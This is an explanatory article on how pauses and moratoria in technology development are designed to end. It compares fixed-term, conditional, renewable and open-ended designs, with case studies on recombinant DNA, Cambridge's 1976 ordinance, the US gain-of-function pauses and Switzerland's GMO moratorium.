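# Fixed-term and open-ended pauses in technology development, and what happens when they expire

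## The ways a pause can end

A pause in technology development is a voluntary or ordered halt to developing or using a technology. Its backers intend to review or end the halt later. A moratorium is a pause imposed by a law, a regulator or a formal agreement. Since the 1970s, scientists, governments and companies have begun or called for pauses in work on recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops, nuclear power stations, facial recognition, data centres and the training of advanced AI models. Some of the pauses that took effect ended within months, while others have lasted decades.

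Few scholars have compared moratoria. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) looked at twelve, from commercial whaling to human cloning. They define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity, and place it between consent and prohibition. A moratorium may lead to a permanent ban, or the activity may resume, with or without new controls. Whoever sets one up must decide which activities it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds, and how it ends.

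### What a pause halts

A pause on research stops experiments. A pause on use allows research to continue but stops people from selling or applying the results. A pause on building stops new plants or sites but usually allows existing ones to keep running.

A pause proposed for heritable gene editing would have applied to its use but not to laboratory research. In March 2019 eighteen researchers, including two pioneers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, called for a worldwide halt to making genetically modified children, as Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* reported. Scientists could still have edited eggs, sperm and embryos in the laboratory as long as they did not aim to produce a living child, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published*.

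The activities a pause covers affect how it ends. A pause that is meant to last until there is evidence of safety can continue indefinitely if it also stops the experiments that would supply that evidence. Herzog and Parson therefore argue that a moratorium meant to manage risk must cover the risky activity without obstructing the research needed to assess it.

The line between research and deployment can be hard to draw. In solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, a large enough test is physically the same act as deployment. In 2023, the Climate Overshoot Commission, an international group of former political leaders, proposed a moratorium on any activity large enough to risk significant harm across borders, whatever its purpose. The moratorium would not cover small outdoor experiments. Edward Parson, who advised the Commission's secretariat, explains the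 reasoning in *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (Legal Planet, 2023).

### Four designs

Herzog and Parson list three ways to specify when a pause ends: after a set length of time, after an outside event such as a given rise in global temperature, or through a decision procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. In practice, pauses follow four broad designs. For each, the key question is who must act to end the pause and who must act to continue it. Passing a law or winning a vote among many governments takes time and allies, so the side that doesn't need to act has the easier task.

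A fixed-term pause ends on a date set at the start, without anyone having to act. People who want it to continue must win a new decision to extend it, so inaction helps the pause's opponents. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that the United States banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and that the ban lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent.

A conditional pause has no end date and continues by default until a stated condition holds. People who want it to end must bring the condition about and then persuade whoever judges the matter that they have done so. This is easy to judge if the condition is a temperature reading, but the condition is often vaguer. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to hold off from climate-related geoengineering in the absence of "transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms".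 Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* points out that governments would differ widely over what counts as effective. Even people who want good rules might disagree on whether the test should be a level of scientific understanding, a voting procedure or a particular climate emergency. A pause with such a vague condition can last for years without anyone choosing that.

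A conditional pause can have a long-stop date, the latest date on which it ends, whether or not its condition has been met. A Just Security article opposes a geoengineering moratorium but accepts that a time limit on the search for agreed rules might keep a moratorium from dragging on.

Whether a rule continues can also depend on a condition. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes laws that expire unless an evaluation shows that they work. Drafters can let a good evaluation keep the law in force automatically, or they can let it merely permit renewal, so that the law still expires unless legislators vote to renew it.

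A renewable term is a fixed-term pause whose rules lay down in advance how an extension works. It ends if nobody acts, and its supporters have to win again at each interval. How hard that is depends on the voting rule. California's planning law, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, lets a city or county halt a land use by urgent ordinance while it studies new zoning:

- The first halt lasts 45 days. The council may extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and then by one year, for a total of about two years. It may not extend it a third time.
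- Every step needs a four-fifths vote. On a five-member council, two members who withhold their votes can end the pause at its next expiry.
- Ten days before each expiry the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the original problem.
- The council cannot restart the clock with a fresh ordinance unless a different event or set of circumstances calls for one.

Renewal is even more fragile when it requires consensus. From 1998, World Trade Organization members regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). This moratorium is a trade rule and halts no technology, but it expires in the same way. At a conference in Cameroon in March 2026, 164 members agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to the American account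 in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The moratorium lapsed. A later meeting of the organization's General Council produced no decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The fourth design specifies no end. The best-known case is the whaling moratorium of 1982. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter", and requires the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018*, 2018). The moratorium, described in Just Security as a de facto ban, was still in place when the Commission's September 2024 meeting closed (Earth Negotiations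 Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024).

The customs and whaling moratoriums both give power to a minority, with opposite results. Two countries could end the customs moratorium against the wishes of 164 because continuing it required a decision. The whaling moratorium stays in force unless the commission votes to end it, and a little over a quarter of the votes is enough to block that.

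### The default at expiry

The default at expiry is what the rules become on the end date if nobody makes a new decision. Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their defaults, and that this difference matters a great deal because legislating takes time and effort. Blocking the repeal of a law is almost certainly easier than passing a new one. Elbridge Gerry made a similar point in the first US Congress, arguing during a debate on import duties that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal.

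Suppose a parliament halts sales of a new headband that stimulates the brain with weak electric currents. The pause lasts two years, and the health regulator must write the successor rules, the lasting safety rules that will replace the pause, by month 24. The law makes no provision for a late regulator, so the default at expiry is that anyone may sell the headband under ordinary consumer law. In month 22 the regulator has only a draft. It has not consulted the public, and its engineers have not yet agreed on a test for a safe current. Four choices are open.

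Parliament can extend the pause, for example by a year. The regulator would welcome the time, and so would doctors who fear injuries and firms that sell competing treatments. Manufacturers that have kept staff and factory space ready for month 25 would oppose the extension. Its supporters need a majority within two months, and both sides will bargain knowing that another deadline may follow this one.

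Parliament can also let the pause lapse, which takes no vote. This would appeal to manufacturers with finished stock, customers who have waited two years, and legislators who disliked the pause from the start. A cautious manufacturer might not want it, because a rival's badly made headband could injure people and ruin the market for everybody. Strict rules also become harder to impose once thousands of households own the device.

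The regulator can put its unfinished rules into force. That suits officials who want to meet their deadline, legislators who promised rules by month 24, and any manufacturer whose headband passes the draft test. People who expected a consultation lose their chance to comment. A company that fails the test may well sue over a standard that the regulator's own engineers doubt.

Parliament can also make the ban permanent, in which case nobody needs to finish the rules. People who think it wrong to sell brain stimulation to the public at all would want this, and the firms with competing treatments would be content with it. Herzog and Parson found opponents on principle in several of their real cases. Their objection is moral, so no safety study will satisfy them. They accept a moratorium when they lack the support for a ban, and some hope to turn it into one later. They therefore want the moratorium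 to be broad and hard to end.

If the law instead continued the pause until the regulator's rules took effect, the manufacturers would have to press for the rules to be finished, even though the draft and everyone's aims were the same as before. They might offer the regulator test data or lobby for a bigger drafting budget. The device's opponents could prolong the pause by asking for one more study. Parliament could also have written that the latest draft takes effect in month 24, and then the two sides would have started arguing much earlier, about what the draft should contain. Under any of these defaults, a manufacturer in month 22 has to decide whether to hire a sales force before it knows the outcome, and waiting has value because the money cannot be recovered once it is committed.

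### Why set a date, and why leave one out

The main reasons to set an end date are that it forces a review and makes the pause easier to accept. The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, and Gersen quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument that the limit would force Congress to deliberate again and hold a formal vote in front of its constituents. Gersen thinks end dates suit newly recognized risks especially well, since people often overestimate such risks at first and legislators know more by the second vote. He concedes that the benefit shrinks if legislators give a law less thought because it is temporary.

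Evidence that an end date makes a law easier to accept is mixed. Underhill and Ayres explain that, in principle, an end date gives a law's opponents a second chance and puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to renew it. They cite a sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of the bills with time limits passed, compared with 5% of the rest. But when they randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read laws with or without an end date, the date did not raise overall support. It made liberals more favourable to conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more favourable to liberal ones. The experiment tested members of the public on laws about drug overdoses and public health insurance, so it is weaker evidence about legislators, who can trade an end date for a vote.

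The main reason to leave a pause open-ended is that nobody knows how long the required work will take. The Climate Overshoot Commission said that any large-scale geoengineering should wait until there is enough knowledge and an adequate system of governance, and it set no time limit. Parson doubts that it could realistically have set one.

The calls for a pause on heritable gene editing illustrate his difficulty. The 2019 call suggested about five years. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations asked for ten, in Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the three, said in a statement in Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream* that scientists lack the tools to make such editing safe now and "for at least the next 10 years". Levine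 gave a reason not to end the pause sooner, but he did not predict that the tools would exist in 2035.

A pause can combine a date with conditions, as the 2019 call did. After a blanket halt for a fixed period, each country would still have withheld approval for clinical use until it had given public notice, consulted other countries, justified the application and established a broad consensus in its own society. *One Week Later*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, lists these conditions.

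A 45-day halt on building in a Californian city and a worldwide halt on whaling have little in common on the surface. The same five questions still make them, and the pauses in between, comparable:

- Why did the authors of the pause choose this length, or decline to choose one?
- What did they expect to be ready by the end? It might be rules, evidence, safer technology or public agreement.
- Was it ready?
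- What happened when the time came: an extension, a lapse, successor rules or a permanent ban?
- What did the companies or researchers under the pause do in the meantime?

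## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: pauses that waited for rules

In 1974, 2014 and 2025, biologists in the United States stopped certain experiments without setting an end date, expecting to resume once there were rules for doing them safely. The first halt was voluntary, and federal guidelines replaced it within two years. The second lasted more than three years. The third was still in force in September 2026, after sixteen months. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead tried a pause with a fixed end date.

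### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. By 1974 biologists could join foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and had already used this method to multiply frog DNA in bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A hazardous piece of DNA might therefore spread unpredictably.

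In July 1974, eleven scientists chaired by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, set out this worry in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, so much recombinant DNA work could continue.

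The letter gives two different conditions for ending the halt. Near the start, Berg's group asked for a delay until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. In the last sentence, they asked colleagues to wait "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there was some resolution of the open questions. The second condition is much easier to meet, since an attempt to evaluate the hazards counts even if it fails. Neither condition includes a date or specifies who would decide whether it had been met.

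The group asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines. The pause had no end date, but the group also called for an international meeting early in 1975, where the people affected would discuss ending it.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium. That is a strong claim about a voluntary request, but the signatures help to explain why compliance was high. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two pioneers of the technique, both signed. The delay they requested would also hold up their own field.

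About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Three working groups had prepared assessments, one each on plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from more complex organisms. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how to do the work safely.

Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments would also require weakened bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments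 remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

Scientists had not met the first condition under the stricter wording of 1974. The organizers wrote that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria fared in the outside world. Scientists had made more progress on the second condition, a way to stop the molecules spreading. Participants had realized that they could build weakened strains that might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but the strains were still in development. The conference therefore tied each experiment to a level of protection, so that researchers whose work needed a weakened strain had to wait for one while others could start. It also recommended strict standards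 at first, to be relaxed or tightened as evidence came in.

The organizers urged scientists to follow these proposals until national bodies wrote their own codes. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines classified experiments by the physical containment they required, from P1 to P4.

The pause was short for one with no end date, for several reasons. Few laboratories could do the work. The 1974 letter mentions "several groups" planning such experiments, and one conference could bring together much of the field. That conference was only seven months away. Its organizers included people who had called for the pause and wanted to resume their own delayed work, and they had a large say in whether the conditions for ending it were good enough. NIH funded much of the American research and could attach rules to its grants without waiting for Congress. There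 was also little commercial interest, since the technique had no practical application yet.

The guidelines that followed the pause were already about fifty years old when NIH proposed replacing them in August 2026 with a policy covering all biological hazards, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). NIH took comments until 19 October.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

The NIH guidelines set safety rules for researchers but gave people living near a laboratory no say. In 1976 Harvard planned a special facility for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, and a local weekly published an exposé. The city council held two crowded hearings, on 23 June and 7 July. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Lower-risk experiments could continue.

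The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of citizens, to recommend during the moratorium what the city should do. Three months were not enough, so the council extended the moratorium by another three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

The board's members included a physician, an urban development scholar and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None had experience in biology research. According to Cambridge Day, they ran the inquiry like a jury, heard both sides and united behind a recommendation to let the research proceed under safety guidelines adapted from NIH's. They delivered it on 21 December 1976, about two weeks short of six months after the July vote.

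In February 1977, the Cambridge City Council wrote the recommendations into an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines. It required laboratories to train all their staff and submit a manual of their procedures to a new city biohazards committee. Councillors passed 14 of the 17 amendments they considered, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The final vote was unanimous. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* recounts that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance.

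The city extended its fixed-term pause once, then replaced it with lasting rules about seven months after the pause began. The board had enough time to do its work because NIH had published detailed guidelines that summer. The city could add to these, so the board did not have to invent a safety system or measure the hazards itself. The moratorium's narrow scope probably also helped by giving the universities less reason to fight it.

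Cambridge still relies on the federal guidelines, but its ordinance now includes default rules for when they change or are abolished. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), federal changes to the definition of recombinant DNA count as approved if the city's health commissioner does not act on them within sixty days. If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city. That clause may soon matter because NIH plans to replace its guidelines.

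### Did settled rules attract biotechnology companies?

Cambridge later became the centre of the densest biotechnology cluster in the world, and some historians give the ordinance part of the credit. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler argues that regulation gave companies the certainty they needed to grow. Lenders and property developers wanted signs that a long-term investment in laboratories made sense, and companies stayed in Cambridge when they could have moved somewhere with no rules. Scheffler acknowledges that economic theory offers little support for the idea that regulation keeps businesses in a place.

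Companies may have chosen Cambridge because its rules were settled. The argument is reasonable, since a laboratory is expensive and hard to convert to other uses, but it doesn't show that this was their actual reason.

Biogen, then a Swiss-based company, is a useful test because it arrived soon after the ordinance. In autumn 1980 it announced plans for a plant in Cambridge, the first on the East Coast to manufacture using recombinant DNA. Its lawyer, Kenneth Novack, said that after a two-year struggle the city had decided to allow the research under strict guidelines rather than ban it or leave it unregulated. The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980) presents this decision as one reason for the company's confidence. The article is fairly good evidence for that claim because it was published when Biogen was making its plans, not decades later, when people knew how well things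 had turned out.

Two weeks after the announcement, though, the council decided that manufacturing was a different matter from research, so the rules Biogen had thought settled did not resolve whether it could manufacture. The council recalled the review board, which had been dormant since 1977 (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The hearings would take time and might produce much stricter regulations.

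In April 1981 the council voted 8–1 to extend its regulations to companies. The amendments required laboratories to be free of rodents and insects, although the review board's chairman objected that nobody could keep out every insect. Biogen was reportedly still interested in the city, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Its interest had lasted through about five months when nobody knew what the manufacturing rules would be, so settled rules can't have been the only attraction.

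Companies had other strong reasons to be in Cambridge, and could have come for any of them and only tolerated the ordinance. Harvard and MIT supplied scientists and ideas. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard professor who attended the 1976 hearing, co-founded Biogen. Property also mattered. The developer David Clem concentrated on land within the city and became the largest developer of biotechnology research space east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023).

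There is good evidence that strict local rules did not drive the industry away. There is weaker evidence that predictable rules made laboratories easier to finance, though this is plausible and fits what Novack said. The evidence is weakest for the popular claim that companies picked Cambridge because of its regulation. Cambridge's history alone isn't enough to separate the effect of its rules from that of its universities. Doing so would take a comparison with similar university cities that had no ordinance, or records from companies that considered Cambridge and went elsewhere.

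The 1980 episode also suggests that Biogen could draw some certainty from the city's experience, even without a finished rulebook. The city had written rules before, had a board it could reconvene, and could start from federal guidelines. That may have been enough to make the risk tolerable.

### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, usually to learn how a dangerous strain might arise in nature and how to prepare for it. Such a pathogen could escape from the laboratory. After two groups modified bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, scientists paused research on that virus for about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

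A broader halt followed on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Monitoring and testing of natural viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The government also asked researchers who already had public or private funding for such projects to stop voluntarily.

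This was a conditional pause with an unusually clear condition. It would end when the government adopted a policy on funding such research. The planned route to that policy went through two advisory bodies:

- The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity would weigh the risks and benefits and draft recommendations.
- The National Research Council would hold a conference at which scientists could discuss the draft.
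- Officials would then write, approve and publish the policy.

The government allowed six months for the advice and three for the policy, and aimed to finish in less than a year. A month later, in a list of frequently asked questions, it described two National Research Council meetings instead of one and a process meant to take twelve months (U.S. Government, 2014).

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the lead scientists, asking them to determine whether their experiments qualified. Contract work that met the definition stopped, while work funded by existing grants was subject to the voluntary pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause eventually covered 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

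Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter controls, called it "really excellent news". The laboratories involved had to discuss individual experiments with NIH before they knew what their staff could work on.

The length of the pause probably mattered more for careers than the pause itself. A laboratory that expects to resume in a year can move people to a related project and keep the team together, but this pause lasted 38 months, more than three times as long as planned. Postdoctoral contracts often run for two or three years, so a young scientist hired for this work in 2014 might have needed to find another job before it resumed.

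NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) cites a new framework from NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The government had met its condition for ending the pause, since it now had a system for judging projects one at a time, roughly as the original announcement promised. Experts welcomed the system, but some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

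The 2014 funding pause had a clear condition for ending, but that did not make it short. The target date passed without effect, and the government had set no date on which the pause would end automatically, so funding stayed frozen while officials worked on the policy. The scientists at Asilomar could largely end their own pause by agreeing on precautions. Under the 2014 pause, researchers could comment on drafts and attend meetings, but only the government could adopt the policy, and its officials had no experiments of their own at stake if they were late.

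### The suspension of 2025

In 2024 the government wrote a newer oversight policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and research institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

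The order also called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines this research to include work on any infectious agent or toxin, if making it more harmful or transmissible could have serious consequences for society, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese report on the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted antibody work did not directly involve a pathogen.

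The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no replacement policy, which annoyed both opponents of the research and the scientists doing it. Reason (2025) reported that month that the deadlines had passed and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Its publication did not end the suspension. Over those months, the official description of when researchers could resume had changed:

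- In May 2025, the order required a suspension "at least until the completion" of the new policy.
- In June 2025, NIH suspended projects at least until the *implementation* of that policy, in a notice that the University of Maine quotes.
- In July 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continued the suspension until agencies had issued guidance and set up a way to review projects.
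- Eight days later, NIH told researchers that flagged projects would stay paused until it had established its own specific requirements, in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Because the original order included the words "at least", the pause could continue without any official announcing an extension. The later conditions are also defensible, since a policy that requires independent review can't operate before there are reviewers. But a laboratory that planned around the original 120 days would have badly underestimated the length of the pause.

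The 2026 policy is stricter than the framework that ended the 2014 pause because it bars agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research with any of seven kinds of outcome, if it could also do significant harm to society. Research that only might produce such an outcome can be funded if an independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. Researchers must assess their own projects before applying, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Some paused projects may therefore restart after review, while others lose federal funding permanently.

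The start of the reviews depends on a series of new deadlines. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their own review panels. The policy's opening section instead gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, but NIH uses the 120-day figure.

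It is unclear whether agencies met the October and November dates. In September 2026, the page for NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described all the flagged research as paused. An institution must have its procedures in place before it can send a potentially dangerous proposal to a funder, and the independent body then has a 90-day target for its recommendation. Even if every deadline holds, an institution that finishes its preparations on the last permitted day and applies at once might not hear until mid-April 2027, almost two years after the order.

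Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had welcomed the 2014 pause but was less sure about the new policy, which he thought agencies could implement in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease, Huxiu reports. The American Society for Microbiology, in ASM (2026), warned that shutting down research in some of the broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Supporters of the ban would answer that the risk of starting an outbreak outweighs those benefits. Vague wording is a problem whichever side is right about the risk, because scientists must decide whether to write a proposal before they know how reviewers will read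 the definition.

Privately funded research is mostly outside these rules. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for it, and to propose legislation if they lacked the legal power. In July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the options.

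## Genetically modified crops in Switzerland: a five-year ban that became twenty-five

Cambridge extended its three-month moratorium once and then wrote lasting rules. Switzerland has extended its five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops five times, and the current term runs to the end of 2030. Each time, the government explained why it needed more years, so readers can compare what it expected to have ready by the end of a term with what it had.

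### The vote of November 2005

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on changing the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures, a procedure called a popular initiative. A coalition of environmental, consumer and farming groups used it to propose five years of farming without genetically modified organisms, and submitted 120,824 valid signatures, according to Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2003). The Swiss government, the Federal Council, advised voters to reject the proposal because it thought the constitution and the Gene Technology Act already protected people and the environment.

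Parliament agreed with the government, but on 27 November 2005 the initiative won 55.6% of the vote and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states. Times Higher Education (2005) called this quite unusual, since most initiatives fail.

The new article kept Swiss agriculture free of genetic engineering for five years. According to Fedlex's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2005), it banned the import and sale of genetically modified seeds and plants meant for growing outdoors, and of modified animals meant for food production. Companies could still apply to import modified crops as food or animal feed. Switzerland has authorized one soya strain and three maize strains for this purpose, according to the federal biosafety committee (SECB) page *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

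Research stayed legal too, including field trials with a permit. The Swiss government later said this exemption was meant to let scientists assess the crops' potential and risks before the moratorium ended. Herzog and Parson recommend this kind of exemption.

### Five extensions

The original ban was part of the constitution, but the government proposed the first extension as an amendment to the Gene Technology Act. After that, a majority in both houses of parliament could renew the moratorium without a popular vote, unless opponents forced a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. No referendum on an extension took place. The dates and reasons below come largely from *Legal bases and requirements*, a timeline by the federal environment office (BAFU).

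| Decision | New end date | Who decided | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ban, 2005 | 27 November 2010 | Voters, 55.6% in favour | Keep farming free of modified organisms and gain time for research |
| First extension | 27 November 2013 | Parliament; all cantons in favour when consulted | Finish a national research programme and turn its results into rules |
| Second extension | End of 2017 | Parliament, with its farm policy for 2014–2017 | Rules for growing modified and ordinary crops side by side were not ready |
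| Third extension | End of 2021 | Parliament | Doubts remained about growing the crops side by side, and demand was low |
| Fourth extension | 31 December 2025 | Parliament, after its two houses disagreed about gene editing | Work out how to regulate gene-edited plants |
| Fifth extension | End of 2030 | Parliament, June 2025; lower house 153–42 with one abstention | Avoid a legal gap while the government prepared a special law |

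The government's research schedule made the first extension almost unavoidable. The national programme on the benefits and risks of genetically modified plants began in December 2005, a month after the vote, but its final report was due in mid-2012, well over a year after the moratorium would end. By May 2008, halfway through the moratorium, the government had decided to ask for a three-year extension.

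The government also wanted time to write rules that would require farmers to keep modified and ordinary harvests apart, protect seed producers from stray pollen, give shoppers a real choice, and prevent the crops from crossing with wild plants in sensitive habitats. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Federal Council gave two departments until the end of October 2013 to submit draft regulations, four weeks before the extended moratorium was due to end. This left hardly any time for consultation on the drafts, let alone for farmers to prepare.

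In 2012, roughly on schedule, the programme reported that it had found no health or environmental harm specific to genetic modification, and that the crops then available offered Swiss farms only modest economic benefits. The findings removed one obstacle to ending the moratorium in 2013, but the rules for growing genetically modified and conventional crops side by side were still unfinished, and parliament extended the moratorium to 2017.

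In June 2016 the government asked for four more years and proposed grouping modified crops in designated areas. It also said it would prepare a legal framework if consumers became more willing to accept the crops and farmers showed a real interest in growing them. Parliament granted the extension but did not adopt the designated areas.

In 2009 the government had set a date for writing the rules, but in 2016 it made writing them depend on demand. The moratorium still had an end date, but it had begun to work like a conditional pause, and the condition was hard to meet. Breeders have little reason to adapt a crop to Swiss conditions when nobody may sell it, and unless they do, farmers have little reason to campaign for it.

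### From foreign genes to gene editing

By the fourth extension, the debate had shifted to gene editing, which hardly figured in the 2005 vote. Older genetic engineering usually inserts genes from another organism, while gene editing with tools such as CRISPR can switch off or repair a gene the plant already has. The same small change could arise naturally, or through the older practice of exposing plants to radiation or chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations. Breeders can sell plants made with radiation without the approval required for modified organisms.

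Studer, a professor of plant breeding, argues in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that regulating the method makes little sense when nobody can tell from the finished plant which method produced it. Opponents think the method matters. Messmer, a critic quoted by Swissinfo, says that gene editing is not a natural process, even if the resulting mutation is identical to a natural one, because it intervenes below the level of the cell.

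The Federal Council decided that gene-edited plants count as genetically modified, which brought them under the moratorium. In 2021 the two houses of parliament disagreed over whether edited plants without foreign genes should remain under it, and the upper house was closely divided. They eventually agreed to extend the moratorium for all genetically modified plants and to order the government to draft risk-based rules for gene editing, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*. Studer and a colleague, Bhullar, had opposed including gene editing. They argued in Globe's *Optimising nature* (2021) that even the biological risks feared from older genetic engineering had not materialized.

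### The extension of 2025

Parliament wanted the draft by mid-2024 so that it could debate the new rules before the moratorium ended in December 2025. The Federal Council later acknowledged that this deadline came from the length of the moratorium, which means parliament had not based it on an estimate of how long the work would take.

The government then postponed the bill twice. In June 2023 it told parliament's science committees to expect the bill in mid-2025. In September 2024, according to the committee's report in the official gazette (Bundesblatt, 2024), it said it would write a separate law instead of amending the Gene Technology Act. It planned to deliver the new bill in the first quarter of 2026, after the moratorium was due to end.

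The science committees first proposed two more years, to the end of 2027. Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* reported that they worried about slow progress and the legal vacuum that would follow if the moratorium expired. The government preferred five years, and the lower house's committee agreed. On 6 March 2025 the lower house passed the five-year extension by 153 votes to 42, with one abstention, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Parliament gave the extension final approval that June.

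Under a two-year extension, parliament would have received the bill in early 2026, leaving less than two years to pass it, hold a possible referendum and write the detailed regulations. One more delay could have meant a sixth extension. A five-year extension made that less likely, but also gave the government less reason to hurry. The business federation economiesuisse objected to the longer term and complained in *Moratoire sur le génie génétique* that the government had still not carried out a clear instruction from parliament.

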